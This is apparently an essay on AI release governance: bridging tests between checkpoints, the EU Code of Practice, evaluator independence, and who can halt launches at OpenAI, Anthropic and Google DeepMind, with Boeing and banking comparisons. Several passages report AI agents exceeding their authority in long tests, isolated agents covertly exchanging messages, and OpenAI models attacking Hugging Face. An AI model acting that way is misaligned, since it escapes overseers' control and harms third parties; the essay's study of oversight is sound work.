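On the hard set, GPT-4o's score rose by 12 points while o1's stayed the same, which suggests that the updates made GPT-4o more cautious. The results for harmless requests are harder to interpret because both models' scores fell, by 20 points for GPT-4o and 14 for o1, so OpenAI may have changed the test. If the updates did change GPT-4o's behaviour, an old result might not reflect how often the current model refuses, which matters for severe risks when a company relies on refusals as a safeguard.

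The claim that near-final versions are almost identical to the final one is therefore plausible for knowledge, less plausible for agentic work, and probably weakest for behaviour. It also needs less proof when the earlier result was far below the threshold. A company with both checkpoints can test the claim by running the same automated tests on each and publishing both sets of scores.

### What the EU Code requires after a change

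Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, each developer writes a Model Report that explains why the risks of its model are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or behaviour through further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. Others include a serious incident and the discovery that the original tests were misleading.

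For most updates the developer has "a reasonable amount of time", but if it deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish the report and a full risk assessment before making the change available on the market. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so the rule easily accommodates bridging tests.

This is the closest the Code comes to requiring each new version to pass before release, but it covers only "material" changes. A developer that considers an update minor can release it without a new report. It can't know that an update is minor without testing it, and the Code lets the developer choose when to run the quick tests that would reveal a material change. The developer's safety framework must describe and justify those trigger points. A company could close most of the gap by running the quick tests on every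 new set of weights it ships.

Measure 7.6 concerns a model that already has a report, so it doesn't directly cover changes between a near-final checkpoint and the first launch. Those changes fall under the general duty to complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, again without repeating work that is still appropriate. OpenAI's reasoning about o1 could satisfy that standard if the near-final results still applied to the launched model.

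The Code also makes one concession to launch dates, which lets developers delay the full report but not the assessment. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

### What counts as a release

A company can avoid a gate by deciding that a launch isn't a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 under the label "experimental" and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its international commitments on AI safety.

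The dispute was about publication, and it doesn't show that Google skipped any tests. An experimental release can be useful because it reveals problems while a company can still fix them. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, so a gate should apply when people outside the company first get access, whatever the company calls the model. The gate can be less strict for a small group of trusted testers than for the public.

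Product settings raise a similar problem. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* criticizes the March 2026 release of GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no system card of its own and, to the writers' knowledge, no safety tests. They thought it was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risks, including biological research and cyberattacks. Separate tests for a "pro" version may look unnecessary because OpenAI describes the one for GPT-5's reasoning model as the same model using parallel computing.

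The ordinary version's results may be enough if the evaluators tested it generously. OpenAI's hacking tests for GPT-4.5 counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, which would cover a product that picked the best of eight. If the evaluators allowed one attempt and the product makes eight, they have underestimated the product's capabilities. Measure 7.6 likewise names extra computing as a possible reason for a new assessment, even when the weights haven't changed.

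In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents built on GPT-6 Astra that have their own cloud computers and can keep working for long periods. In new tests of their behaviour, the share of samples in which the agent moderately exceeded its authority rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten. A test of the model on single tasks could not have found this. For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI gave dots the same ratings as Astra. Reusing the rating is harmless for cyberattacks, where Astra was already at the highest level, "Critical". For biology, where Astra was one level lower, OpenAI assumed that longer and more independent work wouldn't raise the rating to Critical. The assumption is reasonable given Astra's scores, but a bridging test could check it.

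A company's own staff may be the first people to use a powerful model, and OpenAI's recent rules for internal use go further than the Code's requirement for lighter tests before launch. Its safety framework requires safeguards for internal use of a model with Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI said it had also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. It paused work that didn't comply. These checks mainly assess whether a model will behave as intended, so OpenAI still needs capability tests to know how much damage a misbehaving model could do.

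## Does separating evaluators from product teams protect their findings?

Even with test plans and release gates, evaluators still have to judge whether a failure was spurious, whether an update is minor and how strongly to word a conclusion. If their manager is also responsible for the launch date, they have a reason to lean toward the launch each time, and they may do it without noticing.

The usual remedy is to move evaluators out of the product team. How much this helps depends on who controls four things:

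| What someone controls | How it can affect a finding |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' pay, promotion and job security | An evaluator softens a conclusion to protect a bonus or a job |
| Their computing power and staff | A tight budget shrinks the tests without anyone ordering a cut |
| The schedule | The team has to stop before it understands the failures |
| Publication | An unwelcome result stays inside the company |

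A team can be independent in some ways but not others. OpenAI had a dedicated preparedness team to test GPT-4o, but the company's leaders set the launch date, and the team got one week for testing. Drug reviewers at the FDA don't work for drug makers, yet the drugs they approved just before a deadline seem to have had more safety problems.

AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares, so in-house evaluators may also gain from a successful release, no matter how separate they are from the product team.

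### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first line runs the business and owns the risks its work creates. The second, made up of risk managers and compliance staff, advises the first and challenges its decisions. The third, internal auditors, checks whether the other two are managing risk properly. The auditors report to the board of directors so that the executives they criticize can't suppress their findings.

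Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the scheme to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Research and product teams would be the first line. A risk management team would be the second, perhaps with a compliance team and an ethics board, and an internal audit team would be the third. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that auditors could identify ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

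Capability evaluators don't fit neatly into this scheme. They are part of the business when they help researchers find a model's weaknesses during training, but they are managing risk when they tell executives whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If one team does both, it may have to judge a model that it helped improve two months earlier.

Internal auditors would check whether the team followed its test plan, without rerunning the tests. In the hypothetical test of attacks on a corporate network, they would check whether the team made all 60 planned attempts and, if it didn't, who approved the cut. This could catch a rushed evaluation that looked fine in the system card, but an annual audit would usually catch it after the launch.

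The record in banking is not very encouraging, since many banks had all three lines of defense before the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Arndorfer and Minto pointed to risk managers who lacked the independence or expertise to challenge the business. They proposed treating outside auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line. There is little good evidence that the three-lines model prevents disasters, though it does make clear who is responsible for objecting.

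### What the EU Code asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses a similar division. Measure 8.1 requires developers to define who oversees the management of severe risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors that work, and who assures the board that it is adequate.

The measure also describes a structure that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient, where appropriate to the risks:

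- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board or the independent body.

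The rule about the monitoring executive is the Code's clearest statement on separation, but it is part of this route to presumed compliance, and not every signatory has to follow it. A developer whose head of research also monitors risk could still comply with Measure 8.1 by showing that its arrangement was suitable. Even following the whole Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

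Measure 8.2 requires the developer's management to ensure that the people responsible for risk get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This matters for capability evaluations because a team with its own computing budget doesn't have to compete with the next training run for chips.

Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, companies should have a healthy risk culture. One sign is that staff who assess risk have enough independence, and their incentives encourage unbiased assessment. Other signs are that employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company doesn't retaliate against workers who take information about severe risks to the authorities. These are indicators, so a company can miss one without clearly breaking the Code.

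The measures address pay in general terms and resources more firmly, but none of them gives evaluators control over the schedule. A chief risk officer could have a separate reporting line, a large staff and plenty of computing power, and still receive the final checkpoint ten days before a launch that someone else had announced.

### Where the evaluation teams sit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, but they place their evaluators differently.

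At OpenAI, the preparedness team is part of a larger group called Safety Systems, according to the company's December 2025 advertisement for a new head of preparedness. The team's findings go to the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the company's leaders appoint the advisory group and receive its advice.

OpenAI has changed this arrangement often. In 2024 it moved its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to reasoning research and disbanded two other teams that worked on long-term safety. In March 2026 The Information reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had handed oversight of the safety group to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. This separates evaluators somewhat from the people who sell the product, but not from those who build the model. To follow the Code's presumed route, OpenAI would need a different executive to monitor the risks.

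Anthropic has a similar overlap. Its safety framework puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out, and in October 2024 the company gave that job to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan surely understands the models better than an outside risk manager would, but his other job is to help make them more capable. Some of Anthropic's evaluators are further from product development. The Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities such as hacking, was part of the policy division until March 2026, when Anthropic moved it into the new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, alongside researchers who study AI's effects on society and the economy.

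Google DeepMind's reports on the Gemini models distinguish evaluations that the development team runs to improve a model from "assurance" evaluations run by people outside that team. The outside group shares general findings with the developers but keeps its test questions secret so that nobody can train the model to pass the tests. The results go to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council.

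But Google has also brought its evaluators closer to the product. In April 2024, it moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, saying it wanted them closer to where it builds the models. That October, it moved the Gemini app team there too. The people who test Gemini and those who turn it into a consumer product now work under the same chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

These documents describe reporting lines and committees in some detail but give little information about who decides an evaluator's bonus or whether an evaluator can refuse a launch date. A company's treatment of its safety staff can be more informative. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had dismissed staff involved in investigating an attack by its own AI systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Three of them published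 a letter about the firings. CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that the researchers warned safety workers would now be afraid to raise concerns, and that OpenAI defended its decision.

The dispute doesn't establish that OpenAI punished anyone for a finding. But evaluators who see colleagues dismissed, whatever the reason, may well become more cautious about reporting bad news before a launch.

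### Outside evaluators depend on developers too

Outside evaluators seem to avoid the problem of being paid by the developers they evaluate. METR, for example, accepts no compensation for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses large amounts of free tokens from developers for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

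Developers also control other things that METR needs. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that this review was only for protecting confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But such an understanding is most reliable when the developer welcomes the findings, and METR had found nothing that would have stopped the release.

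In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work as "embedded assessors" inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with METR's earlier arrangement.

| | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) |
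|---|---|---|
| Pay | None from OpenAI | None from OpenAI |
| Resources and staff | OpenAI supplied access to the model | OpenAI pays for computing and must approve each embedded staff member |
| Schedule | No dates published | Six weeks, agreed in advance |
| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the report | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions |

Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can tell the public when OpenAI refuses it access and when redactions have meaningfully affected its conclusions. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the executives will see the full findings.

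Apollo Research explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of the arrangement's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

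This last rule could prevent false rumours from being published. It would also require Apollo to get a second source or the company's agreement before reporting an engineer's claim that managers shortened a test to meet a launch date.

Critics said the pilot fell well short of Altman's September pledge that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other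 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx is right that informal contact matters. The best evidence that OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o came from employees who spoke to reporters without permission, and none of it would have appeared in evaluation results.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. It also stated that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, a standard that in-house evaluators would generally not meet.

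### Being invited back

Even an unpaid evaluator with full editorial control may want to work with the same company again. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard can't address this conflict of interest. He imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the developer during an assessment and fears losing both the job and future access if the report is harsh. He adds that the standard's check on employment ties doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers.

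METR has partly confirmed the concern about access. It said that its need for good working relationships made it slower to object to redactions in its pilot with four developers. It also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, which a customer or regulator might want.

On the other hand, METR has published findings that developers probably did not welcome. According to NPR, a recent report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development prompted concern across the field and calls for new regulation. Bak-Coleman shows that evaluators have an incentive to be lenient, but he doesn't identify an evaluation in which this incentive changed the result.

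The dispute over which evaluators count as independent has also become political. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that staff move between the AI industry and the Forum's member organizations, many of which grew with money from effective altruism. This movement tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its donors worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that some evaluators had been attacked for their ties to the movement. Industry ties might make an evaluator too lenient, and ties to people who fear a catastrophe might make it too alarmist. An organization can have both kinds of ties, and there is no reason to expect their effects to cancel out.

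### Boeing's employees and their two masters

Companies' employees have been judging their employers' products for much longer in aircraft certification than in AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's engineers to do so on its behalf. Boeing pays its authorized engineers, but they are supposed to put the FAA's interests first when they act for it. Since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed these engineers itself, under FAA supervision.

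In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House transportation committee, which described it in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX. The figures measure perceptions, not how often pressure changed a decision. Still, a formal duty to the regulator hadn't made these employees feel safe from their employer.

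Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. House investigators found that managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that several employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the session, but none told the agency. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure on such employees during the MAX programme.

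FAA managers also contributed to the failure. The House committee found that they had sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected. Those specialists had no financial tie to Boeing, but separation alone can't protect findings that managers have the authority to set aside.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees whom Boeing selects, and those employees can talk directly to the FAA. Managers who interfere with them face civil penalties. Congress also ordered an expert review of how manufacturers use their delegated powers.

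The problem has persisted. In 2021 the FAA questioned a small sample of Boeing's authorized employees, and about a third reported difficulties such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. In 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the expert panel found that Boeing had reorganized the management of these employees, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But the company could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it uses to choose whom to furlough.

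In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for a range of alleged violations. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized colleague to sign off on a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague had already determined that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards. If the allegation is true, the separation allowed the colleague to make an honest finding but didn't stop someone else from trying to get around it.

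These surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show how much the reform reduced the pressure. The panel's finding is the most useful evidence for AI companies because it separates the effect of a new reporting line from the effect of pay and job security. Moving evaluators to another department probably helps, but the main source of pressure remains if product executives can still influence evaluators' bonuses or put them on a layoff list.

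In-house AI evaluators are in a weaker position than Boeing's engineers in one important way. A Boeing engineer can complain to an agency with legal powers, while an in-house evaluator usually has to complain to someone who also works for the developer.

### What evaluators lose by moving away

A drawback of separation is that evaluators learn less about the model when they work apart from the training team. They may not hear that a new training method has improved its hacking ability, or that a low score came from a known bug. They also tend to receive the model late, which shortens the time for evaluation that separation was supposed to protect.

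Apollo Research made the strongest case for placing external evaluators inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that an outsider with access only to the model cannot examine the company's monitoring.

The Boeing case supports the same objection. Engineers inside the company knew about the ten-second response, and the FAA didn't. Replacing all of those engineers with outsiders would have removed the pressure from Boeing, but also the people who had the information.

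This is a good reason to keep evaluators physically and technically close to developers, but a weaker one for letting product executives control the evaluators' careers. An evaluator can sit beside the training team, read its messages and test every checkpoint while someone other than a product executive decides her pay. Google DeepMind's secret test questions are another way to combine closeness with independence, since the testers can talk to developers without showing them the questions.

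Bak-Coleman traces the AI Evaluator Forum's idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. These inspectors work on site and know the plant well, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them and moves them to another site after at most seven years. A plant's owner can't choose its inspectors or decline to have them back, whereas OpenAI can do both with the embedded assessors in its pilot.

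## Who can stop a release, and who can overrule them?

An evaluator who reports that a test is unfinished still needs someone who can delay the launch. AI companies have officers, advisory groups, board committees and, in one case, a trust that might do this, but it is hard to tell from their titles how much power they have. When OpenAI compressed its GPT-4o tests into a week, its Safety Advisory Group could advise but could not change the launch date.

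### Advice, sign-off, delay and veto

In the hypothetical case from earlier, it is now 27 June. The engineers have repaired the simulated network, the remaining attempts will take until 1 July, and the company has promised to launch on 30 June. A reviewer wants to wait. What happens next depends on the reviewer's power:

- With a power to advise, the reviewer recommends waiting, and the chief executive can launch anyway.
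- With a required sign-off, the launch needs the reviewer's signature. The chief executive may still be able to replace the reviewer or get the signature from someone more senior.
- With a power to delay, the reviewer can postpone the launch for a fixed period, such as ten business days. After that the executives decide.
- With a veto, the reviewer can refuse, and the executives responsible for the product cannot overrule the refusal.

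When evaluators face a deadline, the power to delay a release may be almost as useful as a veto, because they mostly need time. Here they need only until 1 July. A reviewer who would hesitate to cancel a launch may also be willing to postpone it for a few days.

It also matters what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. If silence counts as approval, executives can send a 200-page report on Friday and launch on Monday. Requiring an explicit answer makes them allow time for reading, but it also lets the reviewer hold up a harmless product indefinitely without giving a reason.

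### Who holds which power

The table compares the main bodies at three companies. The Anthropic entries mostly follow the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and left the decision-making unchanged from May's version 3.3. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to keep Anthropic to its public mission.

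| Body | What it decides | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it | Record an override leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | With the chief executive, whether a risk assessment is adequate and releases can go ahead | Not stated in the policy | Not stated; there is no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive | The board and the Trust receive the decision and the internal feedback |
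| Anthropic's board | Whether to approve a risk assessment, but only in one special case | The Trust can choose a majority | Nobody named in the policy | None specified |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same special case; whether to request an external review; who may conduct one | Existing trustees | Nobody named in the policy, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers | None specified |
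| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing; it makes recommendations | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | An internal record of the group's view and reasoning |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Whether to require more safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation's board | Not public | Not public |
| Google DeepMind's review councils | Whether test results and plans for responding to them are acceptable | Not public | Not public | Not public |

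### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers from the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The officer is also responsible for approving relevant decisions to develop or release a model.

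This looks like a required sign-off, but the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer refuses and the chief executive wants to launch. If the chief executive can appoint a new officer, they could get around a refusal by replacing the current one. The officer, Jared Kaplan, is a co-founder of the company and would be hard to remove. But he is also its chief science officer, so a refusal would delay his own work.

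The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. It is a tempting excuse because any company in a race can point to its rivals. However, the executives approve the report and can influence how much it relies on this argument.

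The rule also doesn't guard against rushed tests. Rushing a test tends to make a model look less capable, and therefore safe without any comparison to rivals. A report that wrongly finds little risk then needs no approval from the board or the Trust.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. They think this would be a relatively small burden and would make the company meaningfully more accountable. It would partly make up for the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in version 3.0 of the policy. The requirement would still depend on measuring capability accurately, so the threshold should be low enough to catch a model whose capability was underestimated because testers ran out of time.

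In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust some influence over the evidence through version 3.2 of the policy. The Trust can request a public or private external review of all or part of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic promised it regular briefings. Reviewing organizations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. In a public review, reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct.

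An external review doesn't stop a release, though. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but doesn't require this yet, so a model could be released while the reviewers are still reading. External review is therefore more useful for correcting a pattern of weak assessments than for protecting a particular test.

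Unless the Trust requests an external review, Anthropic must arrange one only if the report covers a model that could replace the company's entire research staff or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Trust, the board, the chief executive and the officer can each decide alone that such information is missing, so the executives can't block a review by denying that they removed too much.

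The Trust's greatest power is indirect. Anthropic gave it the right to choose a majority of the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, but doing so would be a slow and drastic response to an unfinished test.

A board's power to dismiss the chief executive can be hard to use. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal, so this was not a dispute over a release. But directors who dismissed a chief executive in a dispute over postponing a launch could face a similar revolt, because many employees own shares.

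### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise against a release but can't block it. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, the group reviews the evidence for each covered release and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. The appendix doesn't prevent the chief executive from designating someone who is responsible for the product. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

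OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore find out that leaders had launched a model against the group's advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but doesn't promise to disclose that the group disagreed.

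Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the group. This would give the group something like a veto, but the leaders would still choose its members every year. It would also give specialists the final say on products whose benefits they may not be well placed to judge. A compromise would let the group hold a launch for ten business days and allow only the board's committee to lift the hold early. The chief executive would still make the final decision on most releases but could not launch before the tests were done.

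When OpenAI set up the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the company announced in its *Update on safety and security practices* that it was adopting the committee's proposals, including independent governance. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, became its chair. Along with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed.

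It gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached terms to their agreement not to oppose the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. Several of them affect who can stop a release:

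- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
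- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

On paper, this committee is the closest any of the three companies has come to a veto. It answers to the Foundation, and nothing in the published terms lets the company's executives overrule it. Kolter has testified that the committee formally asked for two delays.

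The committee's independence in practice is harder to judge. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The same director could therefore oversee the company's revenue and help decide whether to delay a product that generates it. As a modest remedy, the terms require these directors to take annual training on their separate duties.

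The overlap shrank that month. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former OpenAI employee who had advised the US government on AI, was joining both boards. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a full member of its board and of the committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to satisfy the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation.

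The committee's power also depends on documents that OpenAI hasn't published. Not For Private Gain has asked for the contract that gives the committee its rights and the board resolution that defines its authority. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". Halting a dangerous model surely counts. Cutting the testing period from four weeks to one might too, but a company in a hurry could call that a scheduling decision.

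OpenAI's own policies don't yet describe the committee's power to halt a release. Appendix B predates the restructuring and lists only the committee's powers to review decisions and demand reports, and the board's power to reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the EU, refers readers to the same appendix for details of how the company decides on releases. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of severe risks for EU purposes, but doesn't specify whether that board can stop a launch. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. The revision would be a good opportunity to write down the committee's power to halt a release and how staff can ask it to do so.

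### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has disclosed the least about who makes the final decision. Its February 2025 safety framework named three bodies that might approve a plan for dealing with a dangerous capability: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The list used "and/or", so one council's approval could be enough, and the framework didn't state which council would act in a given case.

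Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Both are senior enough to object to a launch, but they are also executives of the company launching the product. The Future of Life Institute asks Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. A council may well have delayed a Gemini model, but there is no public record of whether one did.

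### The GPT-4 test in India

A required sign-off has failed at least once. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India.

In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times a second-hand account of the test from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the joint board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

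Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it investigated further and confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board hadn't reviewed them in advance. It said the board approved them later.

Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors had learned of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned it in the meeting. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own account of the test.

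Microsoft's admission settles the central fact, because the company had first denied it and had no reason to invent it. The claim that the joint board then failed to act rests mainly on Kokotajlo. Nobody has shown that the test caused serious harm. The later approval suggests that an early review might have allowed the test, though approving a test that has already happened is much easier than approving one in advance, and refusing would have meant accusing one of the board's own parent companies.

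Microsoft went ahead in India without a vote by the joint board, so nobody overruled the board. Stronger voting rules wouldn't have helped, but a technical lock might have. Every server that can run the model would check the model's cryptographic fingerprint against a list of approved versions and wouldn't start without a match. Both companies would have needed the lock, because Microsoft had its own access to OpenAI's models.

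A body that can veto releases also needs to hear about problems that don't involve a launch. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. As early as May, OpenAI staff had noticed that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety and Security Committee was told about the messages. The power to halt releases would not have stopped the attack, because the models involved were still in testing.

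### Strong risk officers at banks

Banks have more experience with officers whose job is to restrain profitable risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether such officers reduce risk, using data from 1995 to 2010 on more than 70 of the largest US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored each company's risk management on six measures and combined them into a single index. Four measures concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met often.

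Companies with a higher score before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

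This doesn't prove that strong risk officers prevented losses. Ellul and Yerramilli note that a bank whose directors dislike risk might both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky loans. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that losses caused the weak controls, but a cautious culture could still explain both strong controls and low losses. Conversely, a bank that knows it is taking large risks may hire a stronger officer, which would make strong officers look less effective than they are.

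The index also measures the officer's status more than the power to block trades, which none of its six parts records. Anthropic would probably score well on a similar index because its Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder and senior executive, even though that officer is also responsible for research.

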